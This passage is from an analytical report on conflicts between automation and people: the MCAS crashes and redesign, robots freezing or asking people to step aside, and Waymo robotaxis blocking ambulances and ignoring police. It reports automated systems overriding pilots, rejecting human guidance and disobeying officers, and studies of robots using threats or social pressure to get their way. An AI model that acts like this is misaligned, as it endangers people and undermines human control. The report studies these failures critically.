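Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to end any false activation. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that they would respond within three seconds, trim away the extra force on the column and use the runaway stabilizer procedure if necessary. According to KNKT, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim each one out.

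The first of these assumptions was almost right. At the first activation, the Lion Air captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, but he did not use the thumb switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. He would still have passed a test that measured only how quickly he reacted. KNKT points out that the pilots were reacting to the force on the column and not to MCAS, so pulling first was understandable.

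Boeing tested a false activation in a simulator, but only up to the 0.6-degree limit. It simulated the stabilizer movement alone, without the faulty vane that would cause it. The NTSB points out that the test pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings. The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure can produce. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action comes first.

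The assumptions mattered because they determined how reliable the sensors had to be. Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", which permits up to one failure in 100,000 flight hours. The next class, "hazardous", permits one in 10 million and generally requires two sensors. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the accident. Each aircraft has two vanes, so one failure in that time is a rate of one per million vane hours. A single vane was therefore reliable enough for "major" but not for "hazardous". One failure is a weak basis for a rate, and KNKT notes that the same sensor fails less often on other aircraft. But if Boeing had expected pilots to have more trouble with MCAS, it would probably have had to use both vanes.

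### Maintenance, paperwork and the crew

KNKT lists nine contributing factors without ranking them. Several concern the false reading. A repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the vane a year earlier. The engineer who installed it in Denpasar did not record the results of the required test, and the photographs later offered as evidence of the test were of another aircraft.

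The MAX should also have displayed a message when its two vanes disagreed. Because of a software error, the message appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

The next crew did not learn what the Denpasar crew had discovered. The Denpasar captain reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches, and the switches were back in their normal position after landing. The maintenance engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the wrong problem. The pilots of flight 610 did not discuss the aircraft's earlier faults before takeoff.

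Crew performance was another factor. The first officer did not carry out the first steps of the airspeed checklist, which pilots must memorize, and took a long time to find the page. The first officer's training records already listed difficulties with procedures and aircraft handling, and the captain's included remarks about teamwork. Better communication might have saved the flight, since the captain could have told the first officer to keep trimming. But the loop would have continued unless the crew used the cutout switches or stopped using the electric trim.

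### The redesign

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. It required new flight control and display software, revised crew procedures, a test of the vanes and new routing for the stabilizer trim wires (FAA, 2020). Three changes to MCAS each break the loop at a different point.

MCAS now compares the two vanes and does not activate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This check would have prevented the loop from starting on both accident flights, where the readings differed by about 21 and 59 degrees. The software cannot determine which of the two readings is wrong, so it leaves the flying to the pilots, and the corrected message alerts them that the vanes disagree. The pilots then lose the help of MCAS even if one vane is right. The comparison also cannot catch two vanes that are wrong by similar amounts.

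MCAS is now limited to one nose-down activation, according to an FAA description quoted in Aviation Today (2020). KNKT specifies that the limit applies to each episode of high angle of attack. If the pilot reverses the activation, that correction stands and no longer triggers another activation, even if the false reading continues.

Boeing also promised to limit MCAS's authority so that pilots could always override its maximum movement with the control column. Pulling back on the column still doesn't switch MCAS off, but it is now enough to keep the aircraft under control.

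The last two changes depend on each other. The original MCAS limited the size of each activation but not the number of activations. Even at 0.6 degrees each, seven uncorrected activations would have added up to 4.2 degrees. A limit on each round only slows such a loop, so a designer also has to limit the number of rounds or their total effect.

The new MCAS still lowers the nose when both vanes show a high angle of attack, even if the pilot is pulling back. After that, the pilot can override it, which could be the wrong outcome if the aircraft really is close to a stall. The stick shaker would still warn the pilot.

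### Nagoya, 1994

The directions were reversed in an earlier accident. On April 26, 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally triggered go-around mode, which breaks off a landing and makes the aircraft climb. The crew still wanted to land, so with the autopilot engaged in this mode, the first officer pushed the column forward to keep descending. The autopilot trimmed the stabilizer nose-up to compensate.

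As the first officer pushed harder, the stabilizer moved further, until it was close to its nose-up limit. The crew then disconnected the autopilot, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people aboard.

At Nagoya, the crew wanted to descend, but the selected autopilot mode commanded a climb. On the MAX, MCAS was designed to prevent stalls, which the pilots also wanted to avoid, but it was acting on a false reading. In both aircraft, force on the column did not disengage the automation, and the stabilizer stayed in its extreme position after the crew switched the automation off.

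A limit of one activation would not have helped at Nagoya, where the autopilot made one long trim movement. The fix there was a modification that let a hard push on the column disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. Airbus had already offered it to airlines, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on the aircraft. Letting column force disconnect MCAS in the same way would have defeated its purpose, because MCAS has to work while a pilot is pulling on the column.

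## Robots and people who want the same object or space

A cleaning robot and a commuter share a doorway only because they arrived at the same moment, whereas a pilot and an autopilot share an aircraft by design. The commuter has no training in who goes first. If the robot and the commuter each stop to let the other through, they are in mutual waiting.

A robot can also stall when nobody is waiting for it. In a busy station hall, it may find no safe way forward and stand still while the crowd moves around it.

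### Robots that freeze in crowds

A mobile robot typically predicts where nearby people will be over the next few seconds, then searches for a path that avoids all of them. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described how, when the surroundings become too complex, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe and the robot freezes or makes needless evasive movements. According to *Frozone* (2020), it may also oscillate indefinitely. Yet a workable path usually exists, as Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, so the fault lies in how the robot plans.

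Even a robot that knew everyone's exact path could freeze in a crowd if it had no model of how people and robots make room for each other. Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty contributes much to freezing, so better prediction alone would not prevent it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) does list an "uncertainty explosion" as one cause. The further ahead the robot predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be, until these areas together cover the whole floor.

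Suppose four people, each half a meter wide, walk side by side down a corridor three meters wide. That leaves one meter of free space, split into five gaps of 20 centimeters. A robot 60 centimeters wide cannot fit through any of them, so if it treats the four paths as fixed, it has to stop. In practice, the four would each shift a little, as they would for another pedestrian, and the gaps would merge into one wide enough for the robot.

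Trautman and Krause's alternative, called interacting Gaussian processes, predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, assuming that they all cooperate to make room for each other. Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a version of it in 488 runs through dense crowds for *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*. Trautman's group concluded from this line of work that a robot needs a model of cooperation to move through such crowds safely and efficiently.

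The assumption that people will cooperate fails when someone is reading a phone, for example, or expects the robot to stop. The method in *Frozone* therefore aims to reduce freezing without relying on people's help, but only in crowds of up to about one person per square meter. In denser crowds, there may be no path unless people move. If a robot drives forward because it expects them to make room, its movement is already an unspoken request to do so.

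### Why two polite agents can lock again

Suppose a robot and a person meet at a door, and both follow the rule "wait if someone else is about to go through". Both wait. A designer might add "but go if the other has waited for two seconds". Now both wait for two seconds, start, see the other coming, and stop, much like the two warehouse machines that keep retreating from the same shelf. Both versions fail because a rule that depends only on the situation gives both sides the same instruction whenever the situation looks the same to both.

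*Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that met in a hallway or at a T-junction with room for only one to pass. With a standard collision-avoidance method, the agents reached their goals in 14 of 20 hallway runs and 11 of 20 junction runs. They ran out of time in the other 15 runs. No agents collided in any run, so counting only collisions would have missed these failures.

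In Sun and colleagues' own method, each agent models the interaction as a cooperative game, plans everyone's moves, and carries out only its own next step. This succeeded in all 20 hallway runs and 19 of the 20 junction runs. But each agent initially assumes that the others share its preferences, and identical agents in symmetrical positions could still deadlock. The researchers therefore gave the agents randomly different preferences. If the program still detected a deadlock, it picked one agent at random and made it either more cautious, by increasing the distance it kept, or bolder, by having it assume that the others would stay still. Changing both agents in the same way might only have restored the symmetry.

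A little arithmetic shows why randomness helps. Suppose that in each round the robot goes with probability *p* and the person with probability *q*. The stall ends if exactly one of them goes, which has probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

A stall between a robot and a person ends when one goes and the other waits. If both always wait, or both always go, the chance of this happening in any round is zero. If the robot tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to go, the chance is ½ whatever the person does, and the chance that they are still stuck after five rounds is about 3%.

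A real robot can't rely on a coin toss to decide whether to go through a doorway, because it and the person will meet in the middle whenever both go. The simulation also had a program that could observe both agents and pick one of them, but a real robot can change only its own behavior, and the change helps only if the person notices and understands it.

### Hesitation and other movements as signals

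When two people reach for the last roll in a basket, one often slows or draws back, and the other takes the roll. In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) tried to give robots a similar gesture. Moon recorded human motions in a pilot experiment and had a robot imitate them. In six online surveys, people recognized the hesitation in the imitated movements. Moon then turned the acceleration pattern characteristic of human hesitations into a specification that a robot can use to hesitate in real time. The robot still avoids the collision, but it slows down in a way that people recognize as hesitant.

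People working alongside the robot also noticed the hesitation. Compared with the abrupt stop typical of industrial robots, however, it did not significantly change the team's performance or people's view of the robot.

A later version, the "Negotiative Hesitation Generator" that Moon built for *Negotiating with robots*, did better. It reacts to the person during a conflict, and Moon tested it in tasks where person and robot often wanted the same thing at the same time. The exchange of gestures resolved conflicts faster and led to a significantly better task outcome, without putting the user at risk. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (2021) also reports positive results for the generator compared with a robot that simply stops.

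The difference probably arose because the earlier gesture only showed the robot's state as it avoided a collision. With the generator, the person's response could affect the robot's next movement, so neither side had a fixed right to go first. A quicker resolution isn't necessarily fair, though, since the more stubborn party could win every time.

If a designer has already decided that a person should go through a doorway first, the robot only has to make that clear. Hetherington, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction*, filmed a wheeled robot yielding at a doorway in five ways. It stopped abruptly, slowed down over the last meter, stopped and backed up 10 centimeters, stopped and turned away from the door, or stopped and swung twice toward the door, like someone waving another person through. The 102 participants, who hadn't been told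 that the robot was always yielding, watched from the pedestrian's point of view and said who should go first.

Backing up did best. Participants read it correctly 85% of the time, and it scored highest for trust, comprehension and comfort, although its lead over the swing toward the door was not statistically significant. A quarter of participants misread the swing, even though people were more confident about it than about most of the other movements. The researchers had expected the swing to do best because it was the most human-like.

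The abrupt stop did no better, and a quarter of participants thought the robot should go first. In a real doorway, those people and the robot would each wait for the other to go. If the figures held in real doorways, backing up would reduce such standoffs from about one encounter in four to one in seven.

The scores may overstate how clear all five movements were. Because the robot always yielded, someone who assumed that robots always give way would have scored 100% without looking at the movement. The study therefore doesn't show how well people can tell a yielding robot from one that is about to drive on. Backing up also works only in some layouts. Hetherington and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which a robot that backed up would have stayed in the person's path, so it moved to the side instead.

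A robot may need more than movement to get people to let it go first. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a small robot claimed the right of way at a door without speaking. People gave way in only half of the encounters, because they were concerned with their own efficiency, and some wished that the robot had asked.

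### Asking people to step aside

Babel and colleagues wrote fifteen strategies a robot could use to get someone to move and tested them in two online studies. In one, 61 people imagined blocking a cleaning robot while putting luggage into station lockers. In the other, 93 people imagined preparing for a party that would start in 15 minutes while a robot needed to vacuum the kitchen. Participants in both studies watched short videos of the robots and read what each robot did or said, then chose whether to move immediately, move, finish their own task first, or refuse. Each person saw only five strategies, so about 20 people rated each one in the station study and about 32 in the kitchen study.

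The table gives some of the kitchen results, compared with a robot that said it would like to continue vacuuming and then waited.

| Strategy | What the robot did | Compliance | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Pointed out that the kitchen would not be clean for the party | Higher than waiting | Like waiting |
| Appeal | Asked whether the person would be so kind as to leave | Higher than waiting | Like waiting |
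| Small request first | Asked the person to step aside, then to leave the kitchen | 46%, like the average friendly strategy | Like explanations |
| Thanks in advance | Thanked the person for leaving | 26%, like the harsh strategies | Like the harsh strategies |
| Command | Told the person to leave | No higher than waiting | Lower than waiting |
| Threat | Threatened to go on strike | No higher than waiting | Lower than waiting |

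People trusted the robot most when it used an appeal and least when it used a threat. About a third refused to obey the command or the threat. Psychologists call this reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. Nine participants wrote that they would switch the robot off if it used one of the harsh strategies. Four answered the milder requests by saying they would tell the robot to drive around them, which would often be the simplest solution.

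At the station, waiting in silence was among the least effective strategies, but people found no other strategy more acceptable. A robot that always yields may therefore get good ratings while cleaning very little. Friendly requests worked much better at the station than in the kitchen. About 86% of people moved when the robot apologized, thanked them, or thanked them in a way bystanders would notice, compared with 41% when it drew attention by getting louder.

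At the station, people were more willing to move if the robot seemed to have more power over the situation, but in the kitchen they were less willing. Babel and colleagues suggest that people may see the robot as a representative of the cleaning company in a public place, but see themselves as the robot's owner at home.

The researchers then observed what people did, rather than only asking what they intended to do. In a virtual reality experiment, 57 participants sorted dishes under time pressure until a humanoid robot came in, said that it would like to continue cleaning there, and asked them to step aside. If they hadn't moved after ten seconds, it made a second request. Six groups each received a different sequence of requests drawn from an appeal, a command and a promise of a clean kitchen. A seventh group heard only the explanation that the robot would like to continue cleaning.

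Overall, between 40% and 60% of participants complied, and compliance did not differ significantly between the sequences. In the first encounter, people rated the robot as more acceptable, polite and trustworthy if it gave the command last or not at all. This difference had disappeared by the second encounter. An appeal followed by a command got 10 to 20% more compliance than the explanation alone, a difference of one or two participants in groups of seven to nine. Participants did not find this sequence acceptable.

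Afterwards, 61% of the participants said that their own task was more important than the robot's, and only 12% said the reverse. The conflict was therefore partly over goals, and no choice of words would have removed it. A robot can, however, make the favor smaller. An online experiment with 103 people, who met the robot six times over two sessions, compared an appeal, a command and a request that played down the size of the favor. It also varied whether the robot thanked people who complied. The smaller-sounding request combined with thanks worked best, and it was the only combination that made people about as willing to comply with the robot as with a member of their household. Trust in the robot grew over time. The favor has to be as small as the robot claims, because by the sixth encounter the person knows how long the robot takes.

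### The robot at the elevator

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, looked at what people expect before the robot asks for anything. In this online study, 335 people imagined coming home with heavy shopping and reaching their building's only elevator at the same time as a food delivery robot. The elevator had room for just one of them. Participants who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

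Before each encounter, participants read either that the robot would give priority to humans or that it would not always do so. In the first encounter, the robot didn't speak. In the second, it asked for priority with either an appeal or a command, and explained that the food would get cold.

| Expected robot | Request | What the robot then did | Would let it go first, no request | Would let it go first, with request |
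|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| Submissive | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| Assertive | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| Submissive | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| Submissive | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
| Assertive | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |

A request helped in every group, though the rise from 34% to 50% was not statistically significant. The robot gave its reason every time it asked, so some people may have moved because of the cold food and not because of the request.

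People accepted and trusted the robot more when it made an appeal than when it gave a command, and they showed less reactance. In all three comparisons, a larger share of people let the robot go first after the appeal. The difference was 18 percentage points in two of them, and both narrowly missed statistical significance. Babel and colleagues report that the appeal was no more effective than the command, but a modest advantage for the appeal seems more likely than no difference.

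The researchers emphasize the 83% for a robot that people expected to be assertive and that asked politely and then went first. Participants had seen the robot go first in the silent round, but they chose before seeing its final move in this encounter, so that move can't have influenced their choice. The 83% was also not significantly higher than the 68% in the group with a submissive robot that waited. The expectation probably helped, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 83% alone suggests.

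In the study, the robot also overrode some participants by entering the elevator after they had chosen to take it themselves. Those who had expected the robot to wait accepted it much less than people who had let it go first, and they reported about twice as much reactance. A polite request beforehand did not prevent this.

### Permission and explanation

Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, examined asking and explaining separately. Twenty participants sat at a small table working on a connect-the-dots puzzle. Red tape about a meter away marked their comfort zone, and the researchers told them that no robot should cross it. Pepper, a 1.2-meter-tall humanoid robot controlled by an experimenter, had to come half a meter over the line to scan the puzzle.

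Each participant went through four versions. The robot either asked permission to cross or crossed without asking, and it either explained why or did not. Participants then rated their trust in it.

Participants trusted the robot significantly more when it asked permission to cross (*F*(1, 19) = 23.84, *p* < 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on trust (*p* = 0.49) and did not reduce the effect of crossing without permission. In interviews, participants said that being asked gave them a sense of control and showed respect for their boundaries. One was offended by the uninvited crossing and hesitated to show the robot the drawing, even after hearing the reason.

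Explanations may still be useful. When the robot crossed without asking, it explained itself only afterwards. One participant said that an explanation should come before the crossing or not at all, and another would have preferred the robot to stop at the line, give its reason and then come closer. Welzel and colleagues did not test that version. When the robot did ask, the task was so simple that some participants saw no need for an explanation.

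The instructions may also have enlarged the effect of control. Participants had just heard that no robot should cross the line, so when a robot crossed uninvited, some of the lost trust may have come from the broken rule rather than from having a decision taken away from them. Repeating the experiment without the announcement could test this.

Asking for permission can also leave both sides waiting, as when an autopilot needs consent from a busy pilot. Someone absorbed in a puzzle may not answer a robot's request, so the robot needs something else to do if the person refuses or doesn't respond.

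Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied robots that offer such an alternative. In one scenario, someone asks a robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household has told it to keep the counter clear because of wet paint. The robot puts them on the table and explains why. Among 162 online participants, trust and satisfaction were higher when the robot found a substitute and explained it than when it did neither. The comparison doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, since people may have been satisfied with the substitute alone. A second study, with 24 people and a physical robot, found that the best approach depended on the type and severity of the risk, so a substitute that works for groceries may not work when safety or privacy is at risk.

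### Whether a robot should persuade anyone

One objection is that a machine should not persuade people to get out of its way. Several of the fifteen strategies appeal to people's feelings or rely on social pressure as well as giving information. A robot that calls itself a poor cleaner is asking for sympathy, and a public thank-you works partly because other people hear it. At the station, people's willingness to move did not correlate significantly with how acceptable they found the robot's behavior, but it rose with how powerful the robot seemed, which looks more like deference than agreement. Babel and colleagues also mention experiments modeled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which people obeyed a robot's commands to do an ethically questionable task.

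Babel and colleagues reply that a robot that always yields can also harm people. A delivery robot acts for somebody, and if it always waits, a customer gets cold food or a patient gets medicine late. The researchers therefore ask whether people should see service robots as proxies for humans, with some claim to priority, and whether society needs a "mindset change" about the robots' status.

They also propose limits on the robot's assertiveness. A robot should perhaps be assertive only if there is no other way to solve the conflict, and its request should not restrict people's freedom of choice. People should perhaps always be able to refuse without fear of consequences such as shame. Designers also need to protect people who can't easily give way, such as an older person who needs the elevator. The 2021 paper adds that the robot should first check whether the person is able to move, and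 that it must never use violence. After the virtual reality experiment, the group described compliance of 90 to 100% as undesirable for a household robot outside an emergency. It suggested a benchmark of about 70%, the rate at which people comply with polite requests from other people.

These limits rule out some of the group's own methods. In 2021 the researchers recommended the public thank-you for public places. In 2024 they wanted people to be able to refuse without shame, but an audience can make refusing embarrassing. A true explanation and a polite appeal fit the limits more easily. People accepted both about as readily as silent waiting, so a designer would lose little by avoiding methods that rely on pity or an audience.

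Attempts to change what people expect of robots are harder to judge. A notice that a robot doesn't always give way is useful because someone with heavy shopping can plan around it. A campaign to make people regard robots as equals would mean expecting them to yield before they know what a particular robot is carrying or for whom. The strongest reason to give a robot priority is that a person is waiting for its delivery, and the robot can tell people this.

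### Videos and real doorways

Most of these compliance figures come from people who watched a video and then said what they would do. There is some support for this method. Babel and colleagues cite a comparison in which people rated a robot's acceptability and politeness similarly online and in a laboratory. Hetherington and colleagues cite another in which video and live trials gave consistent results about the direction from which a robot should approach someone.

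Those comparisons concern opinions and preferences. Whether someone steps aside also depends on the robot's size, speed and weight, which a video conveys poorly. The highest figures, 86% at the station and 83% at the elevator, come from studies in which people gave way with one click. In the physical doorway experiment, people gave way to the robot half of the time, and in virtual reality 40 to 60% complied. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, however, and the kitchen study produced low figures even though it was online. Still, the ranking of appeals above commands is probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

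Even the ranking may change as people get used to robots, since polite sequences had an advantage in virtual reality for only one encounter. It may also differ between countries. The researchers mention a study in which Germans and Chinese people judged an assertive delivery robot differently, and the participants in their own virtual reality experiment were mostly psychology students.

Participants in the online elevator study also could only watch the robot go in first, whereas a person in a real lobby could create a deadlock by stepping into the doorway and staying there. Babel and colleagues note that participants at a real elevator could have interfered with the robot, which would have spoiled the controlled comparison.

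## Driverless cars that block or defy emergency crews

A police officer can order a driver to stop, turn around or go through a red light. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take the order, so the officer has to give it to the software or to someone at the company, or climb in and drive. A taxi in front of an ambulance has no claim to go first, unlike the delivery robot at the elevator, which had some claim because a customer was waiting for hot food. The problem is how to make the taxi yield.

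Three encounters of this kind in 2026 involved Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

### The ambulance in Austin

Shortly after 2 a.m. on March 1, a shooting at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas, left three people dead and more than a dozen injured. A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger nearby stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance.

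Waymo said the car had found the road blocked and begun a U-turn when another ambulance appeared, according to The Dallas Express. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the company said the car was turning to clear the way, a slightly different reason. Both accounts explain why the car was sideways, but not why it stayed there. A bystander's video shows it inching forward without clearing the road.

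If the ambulance was in the space the car needed to finish its turn, each occupied space the other needed, as in the 1971 example of cars stuck around a square. The ambulance gave up its space when it turned back to find another route, but the car still didn't clear the road, so lack of space was probably not the whole problem.

A police officer then spoke to the company through the car's speakers, got in, and drove it into a parking garage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the officer did this within a minute and a half of arriving. Police officials later said it took a few minutes, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). The city's emergency medical chief said crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and the blockage had not affected any patient's outcome.

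City officials also watched a video of another Waymo that had frozen among pedestrians that night, much as robots do in station crowds. The Centrum.cz news report *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, published in Czech, adds that firefighters reported up to five more Waymos blocking the emergency corridor between 2:10 and 2:30.

### A fire engine and a traffic break

On September 14, an empty Waymo blocked an Austin fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its lights flashing. A hotel guest, David Munoz, filmed the standoff. According to the car news site AutoSpies, the engine's lights and siren were the signal to move, but the car did not promptly respond. The report has too little detail to establish how long the standoff lasted or exactly what ended it, so this case is weak evidence.

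The third encounter is better documented. On November 6, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area, using patrol cars with flashing lights to slow or hold all the traffic behind them while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a driverless Waymo edging toward an opening beside the patrol cars and then hesitating. An officer swerved a cruiser into the gap, and the Waymo dropped back into line. Potter gives no duration, but a passenger in another car filmed the whole sequence in one clip.

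Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* adds that several officers used their vehicles to block the car and that the CHP had not communicated with Waymo about it. Blocking can stop any car that avoids collisions, even if its software doesn't recognize a traffic break. But it takes a spare cruiser, and an officer has to drive into the path of a moving car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls seeing a single officer control six lanes.

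### Hand signals

Recognizing an officer's gestures would be the quickest way to end a standoff, since nobody would have to make a phone call or get into the car. Austin's first responders told council members in April that driverless cars usually obey traffic lights but had several times failed to follow directions from officers directing traffic. Fire Battalion Chief Matt Holmes said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles* that the department had offered to stage intersections, hose lines and hand signals for Waymo to train on. Waymo had not accepted the offer at the time.

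Even a car that responds correctly to a gesture can stop following it once the person giving it is out of view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) relays the company's description of a crash on May 8. An officer directing traffic signaled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

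The software apparently treated the order as valid only while the officer was in view. In a Petri net, the place "told to stop" should keep its token until the officer waves the car on. But if the officer leaves without doing so, the car will wait indefinitely, so the designer also needs a rule for orders that nobody withdraws, such as having the car contact the company after a minute.

Hogan also points out that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer. A car that follows anyone's signals is easy to misdirect, but requiring proof of authority would delay real officers too.

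### Reaching the company by voice

Driverless taxis in California must have a two-way voice link and a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, as SlashGear's *Even A Driverless Waymo Car Can Get Stopped At A DUI Checkpoint* explains. The link lets an officer describe what the sensors have missed. Such a link worked in an incident in Austin, but an officer still had to drive the car away.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about a third of the city, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymos stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes. City dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times, and one call left emergency staff on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

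Emergency crews can lose time even after a driverless car company answers their call. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports on body camera video of a deputy constable who had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. Fire engines were already approaching when the company's remote dispatcher first asked for the officer's name, badge number and agency, according to Witherite Law Group, an injury law firm that cites local reporting. Some check like this seems necessary, because otherwise anyone could claim to be an officer and drive off in the car.

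### Remote advice and remote driving

When a Waymo encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent answers or suggests a path, which the car's software can use or reject. The software controls steering, braking and acceleration throughout, whereas in remote driving a person elsewhere operates the car directly.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these arrangements in February 2026. Their replies show that some cases fall between advice and driving (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

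| | Waymo's remote advice | Waymo's tool for stopped cars | Tesla's remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer a question or suggest a path | Get a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road | Move a car when all other remote help has failed |
| Who steers | The software | The car moves at fixed steering angles, prompted by an agent | The remote operator |
| Speed limit for the maneuver | No separate limit | 2 mph | 10 mph |
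| Use | Routine | Never outside training, as of February 2026 | Rare, according to Tesla |

Remote driving could free a car whose software rejects every suggestion. Its main weakness is delay, because the operator sees an old image and the command takes time to travel back. Waymo's median one-way delay to its agents abroad is about 250 milliseconds, or half a second for the round trip. In that time, a car moves about 0.45 meters at 2 mph, 2.2 meters at 10 mph and 14.5 meters at 65 mph, not counting the operator's reaction time. Remote driving is therefore much more plausible for clearing a blocked street under a low speed limit than for driving in freeway traffic.

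Remote advice tolerates delay better but depends on the agent being right. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past without hitting anyone while the bus's stop arms were still out.

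Every company told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its software would ignore dangerous advice. The office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, argues that the school bus case casts doubt on this. The safeguard can only catch advice that conflicts with something the software has already detected. In the school bus case, the software was uncertain about the fact it had queried, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

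The opposite failure, in which a car rejects human guidance, also occurs. A passenger in Atlanta filmed a Waymo that had stopped sideways in the road halfway through a three-point turn, apparently because of some hanging chains. A company representative tried to get it moving, then brought in another specialist because the car was "not taking my suggestion". Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* reported the incident from the passenger's account alone, but that account is consistent with Waymo's description of its design, in which the software can reject an agent's suggestions.

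Agents also don't watch the cars continuously but respond when the software requests help. If the software doesn't flag a gap beside a patrol car as unusual, nobody at the company will notice the conflict. Unless someone at the scene gets through to the company, detecting the deadlock again depends on a system that is part of it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February, or one for every 43 cars. That may be ample when requests are brief and come at different times, but a blackout causes many cars to request help at once. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the San Francisco jam to an "operational management failure" rather than to a fault in the cars' software. The cars had stopped and requested help, as such cars generally do in uncertain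 situations, but the company could not help so many at the same time.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis during San Francisco's December power outage. But Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the outage zone, so some must have stalled more than once. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes.

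### An officer at the wheel

The officer in Austin ended the blockage by driving the car away. This is the most dependable way to clear an empty car that has stopped, because the software doesn't have to interpret anything, but responders need training to do it. Austin's crews had a protocol, while Dallas officials were still working theirs out in March, a few months before the video of the deputy constable came out.

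It also takes an officer away from the emergency, and nobody can climb into a car moving along a freeway. A city can avoid some encounters by keeping cars away. For large incidents, Austin emails the companies to ask them to keep their cars out of a 1,000-foot radius for at least an hour. Waymo says that since March 1 it has updated its own exclusion zones to match or exceed this.

### California's rules

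California regulations in force since July 1, 2026, set deadlines for some of these remedies. Companies must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and their cars must leave or avoid a restricted area within two minutes of an official's request, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company whose cars violate a restricted area can have its permit limited or suspended, according to a statement from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reprinted by Sierra Daily News.

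Thirty seconds would be a great improvement on 53 minutes. The two-minute deadline is less of an improvement for a car already in the way, since the Austin officer needed only about a minute and a half. Neither deadline helps if nobody contacts the company, as happened on Interstate 280.

Police can also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody could have been hurt, according to Centrum.cz. An earlier version of the law would have allowed ordinary tickets, but legislators weakened it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Texas has since introduced its own licensing system that requires companies to give the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with their cars.

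Federal regulators have so far relied mainly on pressure. In a July 8 letter, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, told developers it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". The agency has also begun work on national performance standards and new safety guidance.

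### The freeway ban and the recalls

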